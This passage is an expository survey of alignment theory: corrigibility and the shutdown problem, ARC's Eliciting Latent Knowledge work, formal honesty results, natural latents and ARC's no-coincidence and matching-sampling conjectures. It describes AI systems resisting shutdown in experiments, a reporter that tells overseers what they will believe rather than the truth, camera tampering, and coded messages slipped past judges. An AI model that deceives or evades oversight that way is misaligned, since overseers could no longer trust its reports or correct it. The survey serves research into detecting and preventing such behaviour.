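Suppose the possible values are a preference for apples and a preference for oranges, each with probability 1/2, and that the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other 0. An obedient AI, which provides the fruit that the person's actions call for, scores 0 when v and v′ are the same and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ, so its average is 0.5. A second AI obeys only people whose actions don't match their real values, and otherwise does something that everyone rates at −100. It also scores 0 when v and v′ are the same, but it scores 1 − (−100) = 101 when they differ, so its average is 50.5. Real people's actions mostly do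 match their values, so the second AI would give nearly everyone it served the outcome they rate at −100.

Harms found the flaw himself and published it in 2025, noting that no researcher who had read the proposal seemed to have spotted it. Deleting the second term removes the incentive to cause ruin, but the AI might then gather power for itself whenever a person's instructions were ambiguous. He abandoned the formula and kept it as a warning. He still considers corrigibility the most promising target, though he has become more doubtful that developers could start with a roughly corrigible AI and correct its remaining faults in time. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested the approach experimentally.

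A few lines of algebra were enough to refute the formula, but it took about a year for someone to write them.

### How definite the requirements are

Soares and colleagues define their three-step model completely, but not all of the five requirements. The second and third are meant to rule out manipulation, which the paper formalizes only roughly, as sacrificing some U_N to change the probability that the button is pressed. A robot that takes extra care to make its successor corrigible, and so reassures H, fits that description without manipulating anyone. The fourth and fifth requirements conflict because maintaining a shutdown mechanism takes time that the agent could spend on U_N. Soares and colleagues ask how much U_N the agent should give up, and point out that the answer can't be "at all costs", since the agent might then spend all its resources on repeatedly checking the mechanism.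 They also take U_S as given, although an agent that stops the moment H presses the button may endanger people if it is halfway through constructing a building.

Researchers can settle narrower questions about this model by proof, and nobody seems to dispute the result about successors, but they have not agreed on what would count as solving the whole problem. Thornley's version leaves out the fourth requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down, and applies the others only in specified circumstances. Nayebi presents a construction that is supposed to meet all five, yet a year later *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. It also conjectures that AI systems will by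 default treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable. Both are predictions about what training produces, so experiments are more likely than proofs to decide between them.

The list is relevant to real systems, since frontier models have resisted shutdown in several toy experiments. But it constrains a utility function, and nobody writes one for a language model. Thornley's definition of preference is easier to apply because it refers only to choices. One clear case of an agent giving something up to delay its own shutdown would show that it is not neutral, and people who disagree about its goals could still accept that.

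## Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows

An off switch protects H only if H can tell when to press it. If a plan will end badly but looks fine to H, H will let it go ahead, even if the machine would allow H to stop it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a case where the machine has the information H lacks. A model that predicts what a camera will show has to keep track of what is happening, at least where that affects the picture. The problem, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train a model to report such facts when nobody can check its answers.

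### The SmartVault

The report's main example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators that H can't operate it, so an AI does. The AI contains a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. H scores the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions whose footage scores well.

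H can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door on a thief. A long search may also find a plan in which the thief takes the diamond and a photograph of it ends up in front of the camera. The predicted footage shows a diamond, so H approves. More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled all of them. But to predict that the camera would still show a diamond, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

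To get at this information, the developers add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious approach is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough for H to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and translates it into H's terms. The *human simulator* works out what H would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage alone. H is right about every scene in the training data, so both reporters give the same answers there. When a photograph has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

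Mistakes in the training data make this problem worse. Suppose H labels 10,000 scenes and gets 50 of them wrong in ways that someone could predict from the footage. The human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99.5%. Training that rewards agreement with the labels would then favour the human simulator.

### What the problem statement leaves undefined

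An appendix to the report states the problem in a self-contained form. It begins with a model that developers could train without worrying about honesty. This model has an architecture M_θ, where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, a loss function ℒ that measures how badly it does its task, and an algorithm that chooses θ to make the loss small. To solve ELK, someone must supply a modified architecture that does the same task and can then answer a question Q, along with a training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained model has to meet three conditions:

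1. It runs in about the same time as the original.
2. When nobody asks it anything, its loss is about the same as the original's.
3. When someone asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than some other answer A′.

The first two conditions become exact once someone puts a number on "about the same", such as 10%. The third depends on the word "know", for which Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition. They did not expect one until somebody had solved the problem, and in the meantime, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

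Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest a model knew better than it said. In the SmartVault, the question is about a plain physical fact, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers. The diamond has visible effects that H roughly understands, and the model can predict how people talk about diamonds. Some feature of the model's calculations reliably tracks the diamond's location, and this tracking lowers the model's loss, including in the scene H is asking about. They allow that a model might show all these signs and still not really know.

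Christiano and colleagues also set aside borderline questions. Suppose people believe that a vapour called miasma causes flu, while the AI models flu as a virus. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because the virus is what people have been tracking with that word. It should not say so if someone poisoned them. But they would never accept a failure about miasma as a serious counterexample, because the concept is too vague. They think clear-cut questions may be enough for safety, since an AI that reliably reports whether people are alive and well would give people time to work out harder questions for themselves.

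### The builder and the breaker

Without a definition of knowledge, nobody can prove that a training method solves ELK, so the ELK report uses a game between two researchers instead. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works and how H answers questions. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, the strategy fails.

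A strategy must work even in the worst case, so the breaker needs only one such world, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that relies on AI being no cleverer than its overseers could fail with little warning soon after AI became cleverer than them. In their usual test world, the predictor and H both reason with Bayes nets, which are graphs of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Real networks are not this tidy, but a strategy that has to work in every case has to work in this one too.

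In one proposal, the builder penalizes a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation that goes into the predictor variables it uses. The penalty is meant to favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the direct translator needs only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes before the predicted footage that the human simulator needs.

Suppose the predictor works forward through 100 minutes of events, and the penalty is 1 unit for each minute needed to reach an answer. A thief takes the diamond at minute 40 and leaves a screen in front of the camera. At minute 90 the screen rips and reveals the theft. The direct translator can answer "no" with a penalty of 40. The human simulator has to go as far as minute 90 to work out whether H will notice, so the penalty favours the direct translator.

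The breaker replies with a more careful thief, which tampers with the camera at minute 20 so that it always shows a diamond, then takes the diamond at minute 60 if it is safe to do so. An honest reporter needs 60 units of computation to find out whether the diamond is gone. But by minute 20 it is certain that H will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* H will believe it is, which takes only 20 units. H is always right in the training data, so this shortcut never gives a wrong answer there, and it saves computation whenever H's belief becomes predictable before the facts do. The penalty then favours a reporter that says the diamond is safe even when it has been stolen.

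Other proposals failed in similar ways. One penalizes complicated reporters to discourage the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of H's reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the direct translator may grow more complicated with the predictor and eventually surpass the human simulator. Another proposal uses AI assistants to teach H more science, so that H can label harder scenes correctly. The breaker answers that some kinds of knowledge may take much less computation to acquire by training a network than by doing science. H could then catch up only by using far more computation than the problem statement allows.

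These failures led Christiano and colleagues to a narrower problem, which they call *ontology identification*. An ontology here is the set of concepts that a model uses to describe the world. H might have a variable for the diamond's location with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z). Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter can find the point with the diamond and check which of H's categories it falls under. Christiano and colleagues worried mainly about a mismatch too messy to describe as a difference in the level of detail. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved.

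The game is somewhat like mathematics. A good counterexample shows everyone that a strategy fails, and either side can ask the other to be more precise. But a strategy counts as winning if nobody has broken it yet, which is much weaker than a proof.

### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if it survived all the counterexamples published by then. None of the winners solved the problem, and the results post gave a new counterexample for each main family of proposals.

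Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity, which penalizes a reporter if its answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. Suppose a robber repeatedly tries to raise a screen showing a false picture of the room, moving twice as fast each time, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. Almost nothing in the room differs between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator's answers barely change, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its conclusions as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to the list but a large change to the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

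The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should be useful for this. But the reporter could use its answers to pass coded messages, for instance through its choice of words. Judges can prevent that by stripping out the wording, so in the stronger counterexample the reporter encodes its messages in details that H can't check and that nothing else determines, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

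By this stage the breaker's job was also getting harder. The Alignment Research Center conceded that some of its new counterexamples required further pessimistic assumptions. For one family of proposals, which compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, the centre was not sure that any bad reporter could do the necessary computation. It also admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. That seems unavoidable when a small group has to judge by eye whether an argument has broken a proposal.

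### Honesty in a causal diagram

A natural way to define knowledge is by how easily a program could extract it. We might say that the predictor knows whether the diamond is in the vault if a program of K bits can read a record of the network's activity and return the right answer in T steps, with K + log T below some limit L. An encrypted answer wouldn't count, because decoding it would take too long. But one very short program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", and in any single scene one of them is right. Requiring the program to be right in every scene rules out both, but then a fact that the predictor gets right 95% of the time doesn't count as knowledge.

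Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty in terms of the agent's beliefs instead. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables depend on which. For the SmartVault, the variable Y is the diamond's location, which influences the footage. The agent sees the footage and gives an answer D. An evaluator E, who also sees only the footage, decides what the answer should have been, and the agent's utility U is 1 if D matches E's verdict and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from Y to U, because the diamond's location is latent, meaning hidden from the evaluator.

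There are two of these diagrams. M* describes the real environment and M^A describes what the agent believes about it. An answer is truthful if D = Y. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, so that D = y and

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every other value ŷ, with the probabilities taken from M^A. An agent is "robustly capable" if it adopts an optimal policy after any change to the probabilities in its environment. ELK then becomes the problem of choosing a training objective, a way of sampling data and a learning algorithm that together produce a robustly capable agent that answers honestly. The training objective may depend only on variables that the developers can observe.

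This definition is exact, but it can make the honest answers to two related questions conflict. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 35% chance that it's in a robber's bag and a 25% chance that it's in another country. If H asks where the diamond is, the honest answer is "in the vault", although the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it's gone. If H asks whether it is in the vault, the honest answer is "no". Friedl and colleagues note that H might have wanted probabilities or an average instead, which would require a different definition.

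They prove three main results:

- If the agent's observations are enough to settle the true value of Y, then above some level of capability the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and reports what the evaluator will think.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

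The first result explains why rewarding true answers is a sensible way to encourage honest ones, at least where someone can check the answers. It depends on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have learned an accurate causal model. That theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect anything else relevant to its utility. The second result generalizes the example with 50 wrong labels.

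The proof of the third result, which gives the paper its title, compares two utility functions. One assigns 1 to giving the best-supported value of Y, and the other assigns 1 to matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same policies are best for both. An agent that pursues the second utility function everywhere is therefore optimal throughout training, so a strategy that might return any agent that is optimal throughout training might return this one.

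The theorem applies only to a strategy that is "indifferent" between two agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. It does not cover a strategy that prefers simpler or faster reporters, or one that examines the network's internals. The 2021 report turned to those strategies after reaching the theorem's conclusion informally. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so a method that produced an honest agent 99.9% of the time would not contradict it, and would be a wonderful result. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, though the theorem does show that correct feedback alone is not enough to guarantee honesty.

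A larger gap comes from assuming that M* and M^A contain the same variables. As Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out ontology identification. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your own model. The definition also provides no way to find M^A for a trained network, so developers could not use it to check whether a real reporter's answer was honest.

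### Too many translations

Logic gives a reason to doubt that the shared-variables assumption is just a detail to fill in later. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which pairs its words with things. With enough things available, it is easy to find an interpretation that makes a given list of sentences true.

Suppose a network has a million units, each of which is on or off at random in any scene, and H has answered a yes-or-no question about the diamond in 30 scenes. The network has about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of units. For a given pair, the rule "yes if exactly one of the two is on" has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance, about one in a billion, of matching all 30 answers. So around 470 pairs should match all of H's answers by chance, even though none of them has anything to do with diamonds.

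More data would eliminate these coincidences, but a reporter could get the same effect systematically by working out what H would say and then constructing an interpretation of the network that makes it true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is true under some interpretation, so this can be done if the network is big enough. The reporter would still be translating, but under an interpretation invented to fit H's answers, so it would say the same things as the human simulator. H wants the *intended* interpretation, which pairs "diamond" with whatever the predictor uses to keep track of the diamond, but logic has no rule for picking it out.

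The informal criteria of 2021 are a partial answer, because they require a feature of the network that lowers the loss *by* tracking the diamond, and a dictionary made up afterwards would usually fail to meet them. Another possible remedy is to train the reporter to imitate people who study the insides of networks, so that its answers have to depend on how the predictor works, though it would also learn to repeat those people's mistakes.

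### When a concept has to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must have a translation. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, Λ^A and Λ^B. Each latent must account for everything that connects the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice, without knowing which latent Bob uses, can be sure that hers is a function of his.

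Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras in the vault, with no tampering for now, and let Alice's latent be whether the diamond is on its pedestal. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Once Alice knows that the diamond is there, a flicker in one camera's picture tells her nothing about the other's.
- Redundancy: each observable determines the latent by itself. Either camera is enough to show whether the diamond is there.

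Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If her latent is natural, each camera reveals it, so it is information the cameras share. All the information they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, which gives the redundancy condition.

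The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent. Exact natural latents are rare because they require a strict rule linking X₁ and X₂, but the theorems still hold with small errors when the conditions hold approximately.

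This is probably the most definite result on ontology identification. If H's concept of the diamond is natural, then any predictor that fits the theorem's assumptions contains it in some form, however strange its other concepts are. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the translation, and it doesn't apply in the SmartVault cases where it is most needed. Suppose a thief's photograph can fool both cameras. Each camera then determines only whether a diamond *appears* to be there. The diamond's actual presence fails the redundancy condition, and Bob could predict the footage perfectly with a latent that tracks only pictures. To restore the guarantee, Alice would need two observables that each expose the theft, such as the weight on the pedestal and a reading from a sensor inside it, but then H could check those directly.

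Later work on natural latents included a fully stated problem, so readers could check a proposed proof. A looser definition of natural latents lets the latent contain some randomness of its own and requires only that, once you know one observable, the other tells you nothing more about the latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* sets out the stricter version. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that, wherever a latent approximately satisfies the looser definition, some latent satisfies the stricter one about as well. That August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Two readers, Alfred and Jeremy, describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* how they worked through it for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step, which nobody could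 repair.

On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof, written in Lean after about a month of work with language models. For any two finite observables and any latent V, there is a function Γ of the observables with

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | V) + I(V; X₁ | X₂) + I(V; X₂ | X₁)].

H(Γ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once X₁ is known, and I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Γ is known. The left side measures how far Γ falls short of the stricter definition, and the bracket measures how far V falls short of the looser one. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771, so if V's errors add up to 0.001 bits, Γ's errors are only guaranteed to be below about 1.8 bits. That bound is useless for a yes-or-no fact, which contains at most 1 bit. Other people working with AI models soon reduced C to 96, which lowers the bound to 0.096 bits, and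 showed that C can't be lower than about 1.95. Before the proof appeared, another reader had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture. The proof also establishes that version, so an error in the formal statement is unlikely.

A second $500 problem was whether any two observables have a single latent containing nearly all the information that they both reveal. A reader has sketched a counterexample to the original wording but hasn't worked out every step.

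### The 2021 problem and the 2026 problem

The 2021 statement fails the test of definitions because it doesn't define "knowledge". The rest of it concerns architectures, losses and running times, which engineers routinely measure. It does better on agreement. People who have no definition of knowledge can still agree that a reporter has failed if it calls the diamond safe while the predictor is calculating how the thief gets away. They have no comparable way to agree that one has succeeded. Christiano and colleagues expected disputes about what a model "really knows" to arise only once someone had a strategy without obvious counterexamples, and none of the 197 entries offered one.

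The problem's strong point is its connection to real systems, and researchers who train language models still use its vocabulary. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, starts from the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. Its method gives the model information during training about how good the oversight is, from weak to strong, in the hope that the model can later behave as though an ideal evaluator were checking its work.

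Once someone has supplied the two diagrams, the 2026 version defines all its terms, and a proof can settle whether a given kind of training guarantees honesty. It achieves this by assuming that people and the AI already share a list of variables, which was the goal of the 2021 report. It does show that developers can't rely on correct labels alone when training real models. But nobody can write down M^A for a large language model, so a strategy proved to work in this framework would still need a way to connect the diagram to the network. In its own later work, the Alignment Research Center instead asks whether a network's behaviour on a particular input has its usual explanation, which requires a definition of "explanation" rather than "knowledge".

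## Conjectures that neural network behaviour can be explained

Asking whether a network is behaving well for its usual reason makes sense only if there is a reason. Since the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center has based its work on the belief that there always is one. If a network does something that would be extremely unlikely by chance, some feature of its structure should account for it. The centre has stated this belief in two forms. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about circuits and defines all its terms. The matching sampling principle is about estimating a network's average behaviour, which is closer to what a safety researcher needs, but it depends on a word that nobody has defined.

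### The no-coincidence conjecture

Mathematicians have long believed, without a proof, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, because they see no reason for any digit to be more common than the others. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion, they would expect somebody to find out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The reason need not be a proof. For example, of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 leave a remainder of 1, and in a certain sense this lead persists among larger primes. Mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

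The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a formal version for circuits. It uses reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

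- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The centre suggests a distribution of random circuits, though it doubts that the exact choice matters much. Each circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate takes three randomly assigned wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

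The advice string serves as the explanation. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because an input ending in zeros produces an output ending in ones. The advice could state that each of the last n wires passes through a single NOT gate. V can check this quickly, even though there are too many inputs to try them all.

To see how surprising P is, suppose that a random circuit shuffles all the strings at random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

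(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and roughly a thousand of them should produce outputs that end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The true share of circuits with P is much higher than this, because some circuits are orderly, such as the one that flips every bit. But luck can't account for the circuits with P once n is moderately large. When n is 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the kind the centre describes, and each has a chance of about 10^(−455,000) of having P by luck, so not even one should. A circuit with P presumably has it for a reason, and the conjecture is that a short string is enough to make V accept it.

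V is allowed some mistakes because some circuits have P partly by luck. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different patterns then matter, so the chance of P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, but the only structure the advice can describe is that the first n bits are unchanged. The same advice would make V accept the other 63%, which lack P. These mistakes are compatible with the conjecture because such circuits are a tiny fraction of random ones.

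### Two earlier versions

The centre settled on reversible circuits after rejecting two simpler versions. In the first, C mapped n bits to a single bit, and the surprising property was that it always output 1. A verifier could handle this version without advice by trying 20 inputs and accepting if every output was 1. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, but only about one in a million circuits that behaved like random functions. Ordinary random circuits also do not behave like random functions. In some natural distributions, most deep circuits give the same output for every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising.

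In the second version, C turned 2n bits into n bits, and the property was that it never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer works, because even a typical random function would take about 2^n attempts to produce an all-zero output. But random circuits still gave the same output for too many different inputs. Reversible circuits avoid this because different inputs always give different outputs, and researchers conjecture that deep enough random ones are practically indistinguishable from random shuffles. The centre says it would revise the statement again if someone found another trick that made it trivial.

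### What it would take to settle it

The conjecture is closely related to the question of whether NP = coNP. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, and in a coNP problem, every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is a coNP problem, because a single counterexample proves that it doesn't. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, so that V never accepted a circuit without P, the advice would be a short proof that the circuit has P. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

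The equivalence holds because deciding P is as hard as any problem in coNP. To show this, the centre starts with an ordinary circuit C that turns n bits into one, and builds a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits:

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if C(x) = 1, and (x, y, z̄) if C(x) = 0,

where z̄ is z with every bit flipped. If z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when C(x) = 1. So C′ has property P exactly when no x makes C output 1, meaning that C is unsatisfiable. The centre's footnote says "satisfiable" here, but this is a slip, and the corrected version is the one the argument needs.

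This relationship makes the conjecture very hard to refute. If NP = coNP, then a perfect verifier exists, and it easily satisfies the conjecture because so few random circuits have property P. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, where P is now the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Whether P = NP is the best-known open question in the theory of computation.

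The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, can probably be neither proved nor refuted from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance. It still considers it realistic to find a particular V that would probably work. People who disagree about the conjecture know exactly what would settle it, but they may never get a proof or a refutation. By 12 November 2026 the centre's blog had announced neither, whether by people or by an AI system.

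The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason, and the centre thinks this is more likely than it being false for an uninteresting reason. V might exploit some quirk of random circuits without searching for anything a person would call an explanation. A refutation would probably be more informative, and the centre says it might change its research direction in response.

### A version for neural networks

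In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) replace the circuits with neural networks that have random weights. They first had to find networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show that networks behave this way only if the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

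The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, does not average to zero. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, one ReLU layer raises it to 0.61 and the next to 0.68. In a deep network, all inputs end up looking much the same. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.40, from ReLU makes its average zero, and the correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 to 0.36 and eventually disappears. Tanh already averages to zero.

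Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns a random tanh network with n inputs, n outputs, n units in each layer and a depth proportional to log n. The network has property P if none of the 2^n inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every coordinate. As before, V must accept every network with P when given suitable advice, and must reject 99% of random networks whatever advice it is given.

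As printed, this seems to contain a slip, because P is not rare. Each output coordinate is negative half the time, so a given input has a 2^(−n) chance of an all-negative output. With 2^n inputs, a random network has one all-negative output on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have none, and V can't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. Checking only the first n/2 coordinates would fix this. On average, 2^(n/2) inputs would then make those coordinates all negative, and the chance that none do would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

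Dunbar and Aaronson themselves point out a more serious weakness. The outputs of random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence on one another, while their results for neural networks show only polynomially small dependence. Networks may have to be exponentially wide to reach exponentially small dependence. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They write that if the circuit conjecture is false, we should expect inscrutable circuits to exist inside AI models.

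### The matching sampling principle

Even a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would show only that explanations exist, and V only accepts or rejects them. A developer would rather have a number, such as the probability that a model does something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a training scheme that requires this probability. A detector labels each model output as catastrophic or not. One process searches for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes as common as possible, while another trains the model to make them rarer.

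The simplest way to estimate the probability is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but this takes far too long when they are rare. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three events all happen, each with a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, which takes about 3 million samples in total instead of about 10¹⁸. But this estimate depends on the events being independent. If they always happen together, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

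The matching sampling principle says that knowledge of structure is always enough to do at least as well as sampling. Write M_θ(c, x) for the output of a network with architecture M and parameters θ, where c is a context and x is the rest of the input. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π that is at most a constant times as long as θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, G meets three conditions:

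1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. It is mechanistic.

Someone could meet the first two conditions by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 inputs and a typical error of 1% of the standard deviation of the outputs.

The context c corrects a flaw in the centre's first attempt, in which G had to estimate a single number, the network's average output. The explanation π could state that number, and G could copy it. In the corrected version, G has to estimate the average for a context chosen at random after π is fixed. With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many to list in π, so π has to contain some information about how the network works.

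In general, the centre expects G only to match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no structure to explain. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, and the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those bits. The explanation can specify which 10 bits matter, but G then has to try the settings one by one. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do slightly better than sampling. The centre hopes for much larger gains in trained networks, which have more structure.

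### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would be nearly trivial, because G could meet the other two on average just by taking random samples. But the centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour is deduced from the network's structure, while a sampling estimate relies on untested inputs being like tested ones.

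Suppose an explanation suggests only that a network's average output is 0. G then evaluates the network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, and the output is 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. G, as a mechanistic estimator, must return 100/2^n, because it has no structural evidence about the other inputs. This is the right way to treat a model that may behave well only when someone is testing it, even though the estimate looks perverse. The centre believes that if the output is always 1, there is a short explanation for this, and G would return 1 if given that explanation.

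A circuit with three input bits shows what an explanation might contribute. The circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, which is true of 1/8 of inputs. An estimator that treats the two brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. To correct this, the explanation only has to include the fact that both brackets use x₂.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, to individual neurons, and to anything else derived from the network. One example is estimating the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the scores of the first eight numbers add up to −2. Treating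 these eight as a sample gives an estimated average of −2/8 for all the numbers, while the mechanistic estimate starts from 0 and moves only to −2/2³⁰. The numbers to check could be chosen at random, as long as the estimator did not treat them as representative.

The centre says its views on what counts as mechanistic are definite enough to guide its research, and they may be. But an outsider can't be sure that the centre would accept a new algorithm as mechanistic, and nobody can prove or refute a statement about all mechanistic estimators until someone defines the term.

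### Results for random networks

The centre has made most progress with networks whose weights are random, where there is no trained structure to explain and π can be empty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's activity by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function. Every layer has n units. The task is to estimate the network's average output over inputs from a standard normal distribution, given one particular set of random weights.

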